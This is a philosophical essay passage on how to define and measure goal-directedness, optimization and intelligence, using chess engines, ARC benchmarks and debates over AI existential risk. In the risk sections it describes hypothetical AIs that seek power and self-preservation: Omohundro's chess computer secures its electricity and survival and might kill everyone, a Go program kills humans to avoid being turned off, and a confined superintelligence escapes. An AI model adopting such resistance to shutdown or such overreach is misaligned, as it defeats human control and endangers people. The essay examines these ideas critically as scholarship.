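Later researchers have tried to measure *how* goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into two groups. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much a proposed goal improves our predictions. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Without a goal in mind, we would give each direction a probability of 0.5. If we assume that the mouse pursues cheese imperfectly, we can give the right direction 0.8. The score is the average gain:

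0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always avoids it, because the cheese is equally useful for predicting what either mouse does.

Unlike Yudkowsky's bits, these add up the evidence from every decision. If a chess player had 32 moves to choose from at every turn and always found the single best one, 40 moves would score 200 bits.

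Hanson's worry also has a mathematical form. Any program that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly those responses. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. A system may then score low only because nobody measured the right variable.

The measure may also fail to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) compares a system's performance with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. A weak chess program that always plays as well as it can would score 1, while Stockfish would score less if someone set it to lose on purpose.

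In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective, partly because we can always describe goals more finely. A tennis player's behaviour may fit both the goal of winning and the goal of winning by a certain margin. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise holds that we can generally interpret a system as an agent in many ways, and questions whether we can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

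This is less of a problem for chess engines, because the rules rank the results and we can test for finer goals. For instance, we can test whether an engine prefers quick wins by giving it positions with both a quick win and a slow one. Outside games, we may not know which goals to test for.

Examining the system's internals may help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that had to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards the key.

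We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the model misjudged the route or treated the key as a goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes on its internal activations in the basic version of the task, which had no keys. They recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal, and found that the model's moves broadly fitted this map. Some moves that look like failures to pursue the goal may therefore come from a mistaken map. The study covers one model and a simple task, and the researchers say there is still no established way to attribute goals reliably.

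### The old dispute in new terms

Yudkowsky's term did not specify a system's inner workings, but the internal-search definition does, which revives the old dispute about process. The bottle cap plays the same role as the conversation machine in Block's argument, since each gets the right results in a way that supposedly does not count. People who accept this definition also have to say which processes qualify, as defenders of the process view do for intelligence.

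The prediction criterion again raises the suspicion that we call something intelligent only until we understand it. A commenter on Filan's post argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. The commenter wrote that bubbles in boiling water grow, move, split and disappear much as bacteria do, but that we know how bubbles work and do not think of them as agents. Filan replied that even if he understood a program for a standard optimization algorithm down to the physical level, it would still seem to him to be optimizing.

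Robust convergence is closer to the performance view, especially Block's repaired version, because it concerns what a system would do in many different circumstances, not how the system does it. But it counts the ball as an optimization process, so those who find that absurd have to add another condition.

The new term has made the dispute easier to settle in some cases. Two people who accept Hubinger and colleagues' definition can read Stockfish's code and agree that it searches, whereas the doubter in 2009 who claimed to recognize intelligence on sight gave others nothing to check. The two may still disagree about the tablebase, but they can state the exact point in dispute, which is whether comparing each legal move once is a search.

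A system's inner workings can also be worth examining even if they aren't part of the definition. Someone who cares only about results would still want to know whether a program had learned to go to doors or to red things before using it in a building with blue doors.

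## Efficiency and breadth as the difference between optimization and intelligence

Yudkowsky's term "optimization process" covers Deep Blue whether or not the machine is intelligent, but he always distinguished optimization from intelligence. In October 2008 he defined intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimization*, meaning that an intelligent system gets its results with few resources and can do so in many different domains.

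*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) builds its definition of intelligence from examples. Deep Blue has optimization power because it can steer a chess game to a win while Kasparov tries to steer it elsewhere. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. That breadth separates people from bees, beavers and Deep Blue. Natural selection also works across many domains, but human engineers are much faster and need far less computation. Without the efficiency condition, natural selection would look as intelligent as humans.

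A chess engine plainly lacks breadth. Whether it is efficient is harder to say, because we first have to decide which resources to count.

### Three players, several verdicts

Yudkowsky originally suggested measuring a system's optimization power in bits and dividing by the resources it used. The table compares what three chess players might use in three minutes of thought:

| | Positions examined | Power | Energy |
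|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 23 billion | 3,000 watts | 540,000 joules |
| Stockfish on a phone | 23 million | 5 watts | 900 joules |
| Grandmaster | a few dozen | 20 watts | 3,600 joules |

Several of these figures are assumptions. The phone runs Stockfish at a tenth of the speed of the desktop processor in the project's test, and draws 5 watts. Deep Blue's 30 nodes draw 100 watts each, which is probably too low. The 20 watts for a human brain is Yudkowsky's figure.

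The phone is almost certainly the strongest player of the three. The grandmaster is by far the most efficient in positions examined, because the phone examines hundreds of thousands of times as many. The phone is the most efficient in energy, since it plays better than the grandmaster on about a quarter of the joules. Deep Blue comes last on both measures. Better estimates would not change its energy ranking, because each node and its 16 chess chips would have to run on two-thirds of a watt to match a brain's energy use.

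Deep Blue looks more efficient than Kasparov when efficiency is measured by computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, estimated that chess machines reached world-champion level with about 3 percent of the processing power of a human brain, which would make Deep Blue some thirty times as efficient as Kasparov. But Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of only 3 percent, which would make them equal. Nobody knows the true percentages, and the comparison depends on whether we count the processing power the brain uses for other tasks, such as vision, breathing and balance.

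These comparisons also leave out everything that went into a player before the game began. Yudkowsky's alternative, to consider how much prior optimization produced the system, would include some of it. A player's efficiency would then depend on how often people used it. For example, a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce the training data for Ruoss and colleagues' searchless transformer. That is seven months of computing per move if the transformer plays only one 40-move game, but less than a second per move if it plays a billion moves.

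### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense". He recommended a *production function*, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. A factory's production function, for example, gives its output for any combination of workers and machines, and shows how much an extra worker would add. For a chess engine, the output might be playing strength, and the inputs might be hardware, thinking time and software.

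The Stockfish project's measurements support Hanson. An extra ply adds much less playing strength to a deep search than to a shallow one, and it adds many more positions to search. So if we measure intelligence as strength divided by positions searched, Stockfish looks more intelligent the less it searches. A production function avoids this absurd result by giving the strength at each amount of search, so we can compare two engines at the same amount.

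Dividing bits by resources has the same problem. A program that guesses blindly, using one operation per guess, needs about a thousand guesses to hit a one-in-a-thousand target. That target counts as 10 bits, so the program scores about 0.01 bits per operation. A one-in-a-million target counts as 20 bits but takes about a million guesses, so the score is 0.00002 bits per operation. The score falls by a factor of 500 even though the program is equally stupid in both cases.

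Yudkowsky replied in a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, and admitted that his division was "handwaving". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. The blind guesser would also need about a trillion guesses for 40 bits, so the first mind may be doing nothing clever. For 80 bits, it would need about 10^24 guesses, far more than the second mind's two trillion operations.

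Yudkowsky doubted that production functions would solve the problem. Hanson wanted to look at how much output rises with each additional unit of input, but Yudkowsky asked why dividing a small change in output by a small change in resources was much less naive than dividing total output by total resources. He also noted that many of a mind's inputs and outputs are not interchangeable units. For example, two copies of the same file are worth about as much as one, and nobody can say how many units of memory went into an essay.

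Market prices put different goods on a common scale only because somebody has already worked out what the goods are worth. Yudkowsky wanted a measure that would apply to an unfamiliar mind without assuming such values. If a mind would trade two units of processing power for one of memory, an observer can't easily tell whether memory is really twice as valuable or the mind is bad at using its processors. Hanson acknowledged that it would be hard to identify which features of a system count as its intelligence.

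Yudkowsky fell back on a *partial ordering*, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked. In the table, Stockfish on a phone ranks above Deep Blue because it plays better while using less of every resource listed. In an older comparison with a similar result, Yudkowsky gives Deep Blue a rating of about 2700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, and the engine Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3202 on 2.4 billion. The exact figures mean little, because the ratings come from different sets of opponents and chess programs of that era mostly used other kinds of operation.

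The partial ordering does not rank either machine against a grandmaster. The phone plays better than a grandmaster and uses less energy, but examines far more positions. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but used more energy and examined more positions. Chess programmers can use the ordering to show that their engines have improved in more than speed, but it does not settle the argument between people who admire engines and people who admire grandmasters.

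### Power or thrift

Another objection is that people ordinarily use "intelligent" to describe what a mind can do, not how efficiently it does it. If Stockfish runs on a new chip that uses half the electricity, it runs the same search and plays the same moves, and hardly anyone would say it has become more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, make a similar point about animals. They write that if a rat had human-level abilities to learn and solve problems, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If such limits are unavoidable, a wasteful system will achieve less anyway, so the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and somebody invents a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that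 the resulting machines were intelligent.

Newell and Simon would not have found it odd, since in their theory a machine with unlimited computing power does not need intelligence. Ordinary usage supports Legg and Hutter about electricity but is less clear about search. We think more of a student who spots the pattern in a problem than of one who tries every answer, even if both hand in the same solution on time. We admire the first student's choice of method, and saving effort is a sign of that choice. So efficiency seems more useful as evidence about how a system works than as part of what "intelligent" means.

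### Breadth

Yudkowsky rejected chess skill as a measure of intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he wrote that in real life, plucking the opponent's queen off the board is creative rather than illegal. He wanted a definition that gives credit for such shortcuts. A chess engine never evaluates them because its programmers gave it only the legal moves.

Legg and Hutter turned the demand for breadth into a formula. They had collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In mathematical form, this becomes

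Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the *agent*, anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- μ is an *environment*, which determines what the agent observes and which rewards it gets. A game of chess against a certain opponent is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
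- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves an environment's contribution to the score for each extra bit in its description. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, a person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

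If the rules of chess and an opponent take 1,000 bits to describe, this environment has a weight of 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, and even perfect play cannot add more than that to an engine's score. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand. It might be a game in which the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different one from last time. Doing slightly better at this trivial game would raise an agent's score far more than beating Kasparov raises Deep Blue's.

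Deep Blue's total is slightly above zero because some environments give out rewards whatever the agent does, but a machine that acts at random collects those too. Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue "very low", below a crude learning program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation and takes that action nine times out of ten. They also argue, less mathematically, that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

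Legg and Hutter hold the performance view but require a very wide range of performance. They say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, so their formula would give about the same score to Stockfish, Deep Blue and a program that thought exactly like Kasparov but could only play chess. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is an extreme brute-force searcher. Before each action it considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far and every future that might follow, which no computer could do. The formula therefore doesn't support the argument that Deep Blue isn't intelligent because it searches too much.

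### Trouble with the formula

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. A tester can sample environments, but then the result depends on the sample.

The weights also depend on the reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for the programming language in which we describe the environments. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment, and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple reference machines and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit they have no elegant solution.

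Even with an agreed language, people can dispute the preference for simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the weighting. People may also score lower on this scale than we would expect. Legg and Hutter suspect that much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory input, and wonder whether some learning programs might rival us. A LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, goes further and says that people would be hopeless at predicting a randomly chosen complicated program. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do that. The reply is fair, but it implies that "general" intelligence means being good at the kinds of problem we happen to care about, which someone has to choose.

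The same post questions whether breadth makes a system more capable. In its example, minds are rated from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and the ratings are multiplied to get their overall power. If equal effort could produce either a mind rated 10 on everything or one rated 100, 5 and 5, the specialist would be more powerful, with a product of 2,500 against 1,000. The numbers are invented, but they show that a broader mind can be less powerful than a narrower one. We may still want to reserve "intelligent" for the broader mind, but for some reason other than its power.

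### Skill that someone else paid for

A system with enough separate programs could be broad without being able to learn. If someone combined Stockfish with a Go engine, a route planner and a thousand other specialized programs, the package would still fail at any task that none of them was built to do. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

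Chollet argues that programmers can "buy" as much skill as they like for a system, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. Skill at a task then tells us little about the system that has it. His measure considers how much a system already knew (its *priors*), how much practice it needed (its *experience*), and how different the new situations are from those it has practised on (the *generalization difficulty*). In simplified form, it averages

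generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

over a range of tasks that the system learns to do well. Unlike Yudkowsky's first proposal, this ratio ignores electricity and positions searched. It is closer to his alternative of counting what went into the system beforehand.

The same chess move can be evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a program. Chollet writes that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have learned many other things instead. Deep Blue's builders gave it its skill directly. In Chollet's view, people who complain about moving goalposts confuse the intelligence of the researchers with the program they produced. No single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

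By this standard, Deep Blue and a tablebase score nothing, since neither learns. AlphaZero's training program does learn. It started with little prior knowledge and learned three different games, but it needed far more practice games than a person could play in a lifetime. That is much less efficient than a child who plays decently after a few hundred games. However, the child starts with a good deal of prior knowledge about objects, space and opponents, which also has to be counted in Chollet's ratio, and nobody has a precise way to measure it.

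*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. One speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to this, but agrees that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of it. Someone whose brain injury prevents them from retaining anything new can still reason through a difficult problem, and few people would call them unintelligent. Chollet could answer that working out a new problem is itself a quick piece of learning, even if the person forgets it afterwards, and his own test treats it that way.

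### Brute force on Chollet's own test

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure intelligence in his sense. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling in every closed shape or copying the largest object, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks rely only on basic ideas such as objects and geometry, and each has a different rule, so a solver cannot look up the answers.

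If ARC worked perfectly, brute-force search would fail on it. In 2020 the competition website Kaggle ran a contest on the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 913 teams entered. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks by brute-force program search. The program had a library of simple human-written operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring an object. It tried combinations of them until it found one that produced the right result for all the examples, then applied that combination to the new grid. Solvers of this kind remained dominant for the next three years.

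As in a chess search, the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two and 100 million sequences of four, so a program can test short sequences quickly but soon runs out of time as they get longer. Chollet could also point out that the programmers had supplied the useful operations, so part of the 20 percent came from their knowledge. Still, a method that most people in this dispute would call unintelligent solved a fifth of a test of intelligence.

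In 2024 the best open competition entry reached 53.5 percent with *test-time training*, in which a neural network continues to learn from the examples in each task. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in a task, so a search would have to find a longer program. People take about 300 seconds on a typical task, compared with 30 in the original. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent.

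By then the organizers had a different worry, that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, covering the likely tasks so densely that the test would contain little that was new. They believe that this has happened, deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's code for colours correctly in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. The organizers' concern is Chollet's objection to skill gained through extensive training, applied to his own benchmark. Models have now nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves one of its tasks has learned the rule and can reuse it in closely related tasks.

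### Counting moves but not thoughts

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no stated rules or goals. The score compares the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen with the number people need. The organizers chose this measure partly because it "penalizes 'brute-forcing'", and they ran random play for up to a million steps to check that it could not get past the opening level.

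Search still did well at first. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a search program clearly beat the leading language models on an early preview of the games. The program systematically recorded which screens it had reached and tried the most promising objects first. The top system in the preview, a learning program called StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 percent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). When the full version came out, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1 percent.

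The gap narrowed quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", quotes results from ARC Prize, the organization behind the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model with a verified score of 100 percent, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. The 100 percent score is a reasonable measure of the model if the adaptation only let it work as its designers intended. If the adaptation helped with the games themselves, Chollet would have to count that help as prior knowledge. Either score shows that a general-purpose model can now learn unfamiliar games in few moves, which no chess engine can do.

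The score does not show whether the model used brute force, because *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning steps or anything else that happens inside the model. A player that has worked out the rules can therefore search millions of possible continuations before making a move, and only the move counts. Stockfish plays chess this way. It may examine eight million positions before it moves a pawn, but that would count as one action, the same as a grandmaster's move.

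## AI risk arguments without the word "intelligence"

One reason to replace the word "intelligence" is that people can then argue about AI's dangers without first agreeing on what intelligence is. In the 2008 post that introduced his measure of optimization, Yudkowsky called the notion of a "powerful optimization process" "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He gave the example of an AI that hacks into the Internet, builds molecular machines and wipes out the human race. You can say that the AI was mechanical and therefore not really intelligent, he wrote, but "you are still dead". The "So what?" reply in the 2009 thread made the same point, using a database of weapons as its example.

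As premises, the argument looks like this:

1. An AI can greatly harm or benefit humanity only if it has a strong ability to steer the future towards outcomes high in its preference ordering.
2. A system can have this ability whatever its inner workings, and whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.
3. So people who discuss such harms and benefits need the notion of a powerful optimization process, and do not need the notion of intelligence.

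The second premise is hard to deny, because Kasparov would have lost the 1997 match by the same score even if every philosopher had agreed that Deep Blue could not think. The first premise and the conclusion need more support.

### What Stockfish would need to be dangerous

Stockfish is a powerful optimization process, but it threatens nobody. We cannot tell from its score in bits for beating a grandmaster whether it is dangerous. Yudkowsky did not claim that every powerful optimization process is dangerous, but if only some are, the term "optimization process" is not enough to identify the dangerous ones.

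Giving Stockfish an Internet connection and a robot arm would not widen what it can do, because it chooses only among legal chess moves. A system with wider abilities might need very little equipment, since even a program that can only show text to one person can act through that person. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* that people would be tempted to let a confined superintelligence out, because it could achieve more for them with Internet access.

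A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that power also depends on the surroundings. With a workshop, the Internet and a junkyard, the commenter might be able to build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island could probably build nothing better than a litter. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he spoke of optimization *processes* and not just optimizers, since producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. That is fair, but it means nobody can judge how dangerous a program is from the program alone.

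Stockfish also has no model of the world outside the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does. Its only goal is to maximize its chess performance, but it works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help. It might study its opponents' psychology, or decide that killing everyone is the safest way to keep winning. Its goal is as narrow as Stockfish's, but it treats things outside the game as means to winning, while Stockfish can only choose among legal moves.

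A model of the world would be little use without the skill to exploit it. Omohundro's computer has to be good at finding plans that involve electricity grids, money and people, including people who are trying to stop it. It therefore needs a broad range of abilities, even if its goals are narrow.

These additions more or less bring back "intelligence", but only in the performance view's sense. A process that optimizes powerfully across many domains comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, and working under deadlines on limited hardware requires much of the efficiency that the definition also includes. People can worry about Omohundro's computer without deciding whether it is conscious or whether its search counts as thinking. The requirement of a world model does concern what goes on inside the system, but people could test for one from outside, for example by checking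 whether the system responds sensibly to news that someone plans to cut its power.

The first premise has a different problem, because weak optimizers can also do enormous harm. If engineers wired a missile launcher to a program that fires when a sensor reading passes a threshold, a faulty sensor could start a war, even though the program steers the future no better than a thermostat does. Yudkowsky's premise is plausible for harm that an AI causes by pursuing something effectively, but other concepts matter more for accidents and human misuse.

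### Keeping the word and redefining it

Some writers on AI risk kept the word "intelligence" and defined it. In their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon defined it as "optimization power" divided by the resources used, as Yudkowsky had. They used "optimization power" to mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, an idea they took from Legg. They hoped to avoid objections to human-centred notions of intelligence.

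Muehlhauser and Salamon also used "AI" only for systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. This definition excludes chess engines, so the engines are not counterexamples to anything Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote about AI. Dividing optimization power by resources matters less to their argument, because an AI that can take over the world is hardly less dangerous if it uses twice as much electricity as necessary.

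MIRI uses only Legg's definition, which it admits is a bit vague. It replies to Searle and Block that a machine can be dangerous without consciousness or other properties of mind if it solves problems better than people can in a wide variety of unpredictable environments.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence by two kinds of work, *prediction* (anticipating what will happen) and *steering* (choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome). *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines and hamster muscles have very little in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of prediction and steering counts as intelligent, whatever its internal mechanism.

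Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose an AI assigns an 80 percent probability to the sky being blue. If its trainers reward it with the probability it reported for the right answer, reporting 80 percent scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, on average. (The website gives 0.64 because it leaves out the second term.) Reporting certainty scores 0.8 on average, so the AI learns to exaggerate. If the trainers instead use the *logarithm* of that probability, the AI gets the highest average score by reporting its actual estimate. With logarithms to base 2, reporting 80 percent scores −0.72 on average and reporting 90 percent scores −0.79, while reporting certainty and being wrong scores negative infinity. Good predictors with the same information therefore tend to make the same predictions.

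Steering does not converge the way prediction does, because two equally skilled minds can steer towards opposite outcomes. Opposing generals may agree about the terrain and still want different results. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect training to improve an AI's predictions more reliably than its aims.

Stockfish's network predicts how good a position is, and its search uses those predictions to choose moves. A programmer could make the engine play to lose by reversing the sign of the scores. But it would probably be worse at losing than it is at winning, because the network learned to judge positions for ordinary chess. A system's skill may therefore depend somewhat on the goal it was trained for, even if it could in principle be given any goal.

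Stockfish is also unusual in keeping prediction and steering separate. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that good prediction often requires steering. Someone who wants to predict how a physical system will behave may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. So nobody can count on building a superhuman predictor that does no steering.

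Yudkowsky and Soares ask only that readers think of prediction and steering when they see "artificial intelligence" in their book. "Words are just words", they write, and they do not insist on the definition for other purposes. By this definition, the stock market does intelligent work because it predicts prices better than almost any individual can. Many people would find that odd, but it does not affect the argument about risk as long as they remember the definition.

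### Müller and Cannon's charge

Some philosophers think that the word has done more damage than this. In Müller and Cannon (2021), *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
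3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the second premise the *orthogonality thesis*. It implies, for example, that a highly capable AI could have making paperclips as its only goal.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true but that "intelligence" means something different in each. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between premises is invalid even if each premise is true. For example, bishops move only diagonally, and the head of a diocese is a bishop, but it does not follow that the head of a diocese moves only diagonally.

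Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" in the first premise means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the second premise, according to Müller and Cannon, the word means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal without questioning the goal. They then try to repair the argument by using one sense throughout.

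If both premises are about general intelligence, they doubt the second. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Someone whose upbringing left them devoted to counting grains of sand could still come to see that this was a strange way to spend a life. A system that greatly exceeds people in every domain should also be able to reflect on its goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

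If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs for chess and Go already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but they cannot leave the "frame" of the game. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win because the point is for both to enjoy it, or may stop playing because something more important comes up. Omohundro's computer becomes dangerous only when it can also consider things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not then also consider whether winning is worth it.

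Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program far better than AlphaGo. On the usual account of AI risk, this program could realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it apparently could not realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider this distinction arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon discuss two assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the AI has nothing to discover by reflecting. They say that people who rely on this assumption should state and defend it. The second is that the AI could know what is right but have no motivation to do it. The argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis, but it would need a defence of this separation between knowledge and motivation. They conclude that no sound argument of this kind exists yet, though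 they allow that they may be mistaken and consider the risk worth investigating.

Their appeal to human reflection is weaker than their argument requires. People are generally intelligent, and many think hard about their goals, yet they have devoted their lives to goals as different as proving theorems, reaching nirvana and exterminating other peoples. Someone who can question a goal may still keep it, or replace it with one that is no better.

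### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied within months. His paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that each premise requires only instrumental intelligence.

He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that it would often change that goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it has not yet changed its goal, it will compare the two by how many paperclips each would lead it to make, and keeping its present goal will usually lead to more. Writers on AI risk call this tendency to keep a final goal *goal integrity*.

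In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximizer would change its own goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then rewrite its goal for the sake of paperclips. Häggström doubts that any part of intelligence serves no goal.

He answers the point about the Go program by distinguishing between considering a thought and concluding that it is true. A superintelligent program could consider any thought that people can, but it would not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. Whether it would conclude that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, depends on what "utility" means. If it means games of Go won by the program, the statement is false,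 because the number of wins is one of the things held equal. If it means something else, such as the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program may well agree that the statement is true and carry on regardless, because its only goal is to win at Go.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a system that did see this would have had a different goal all along, something like "maximize paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch".

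This reply protects the orthogonality thesis but has a serious drawback, because it is open to Hanson's worry that any behaviour fits some preferences. If we learn which goal a system had only by seeing whether it switched, saying that it keeps its goal does not help us predict what it will do. Häggström concedes for a related reason that his reply is a bit circular, since it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal.

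Häggström also argues that an AI could reason its way to good behaviour only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them acts on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but does not rule it out.

Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it might replace human beings with some arrangement of matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram. Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the probability of catastrophe but does not eliminate it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 percent.

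### The argument with a single term

The dispute is easier to follow if one term replaces both senses of "intelligence." In the version below, "the process" means an optimization process more effective than people at reaching its preferred outcomes in nearly every domain, including domains where people oppose it.

1. Such a process is a realistic prospect, and people might be unable to control it.
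2. Such a process could have almost any preference ordering.
3. Many preference orderings favour outcomes in which humanity does not survive, and the people who build the process might fail to exclude them.
4. Therefore, such a process poses an existential risk.

This version differs from Müller and Cannon's reconstruction in two other ways. The first premise is that people *might* lose control, which is enough for a risk. The third makes explicit an assumption that their version left implicit. If nearly all goals were compatible with human survival, an AI's ability to have any of them would be no great worry.

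Nothing in this argument depends on an ambiguous word, so the charge of invalidity fails. But Müller and Cannon can still argue that a process broad enough to make the first premise true would also reflect on its preferences, which would make the second premise false. They had already argued that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout makes a premise false, so changing the vocabulary removes only the ambiguity.

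Critics who link broad optimization to moral reflection need evidence for that link. Natural selection is a counterexample to a general link, since it works across many domains and has driven many species extinct without reflecting on anything. But natural selection also does not plan, so a critic could reasonably reply that planning around human opposition requires understanding people, and that this understanding changes a system's goals. The first claim seems right. Häggström denies the second, and no definition can settle whether it is true.

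Häggström, crediting Stuart Armstrong, describes possibilities between the two positions. Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI's goal could settle almost anywhere as the AI reflects over time, while under the Tall Order it always settles on the one true morality. Between these extremes, the goal might have a limited number of possible end points, some much better for us than others. The AI's designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and their main task would be to start the goal near a good end point.

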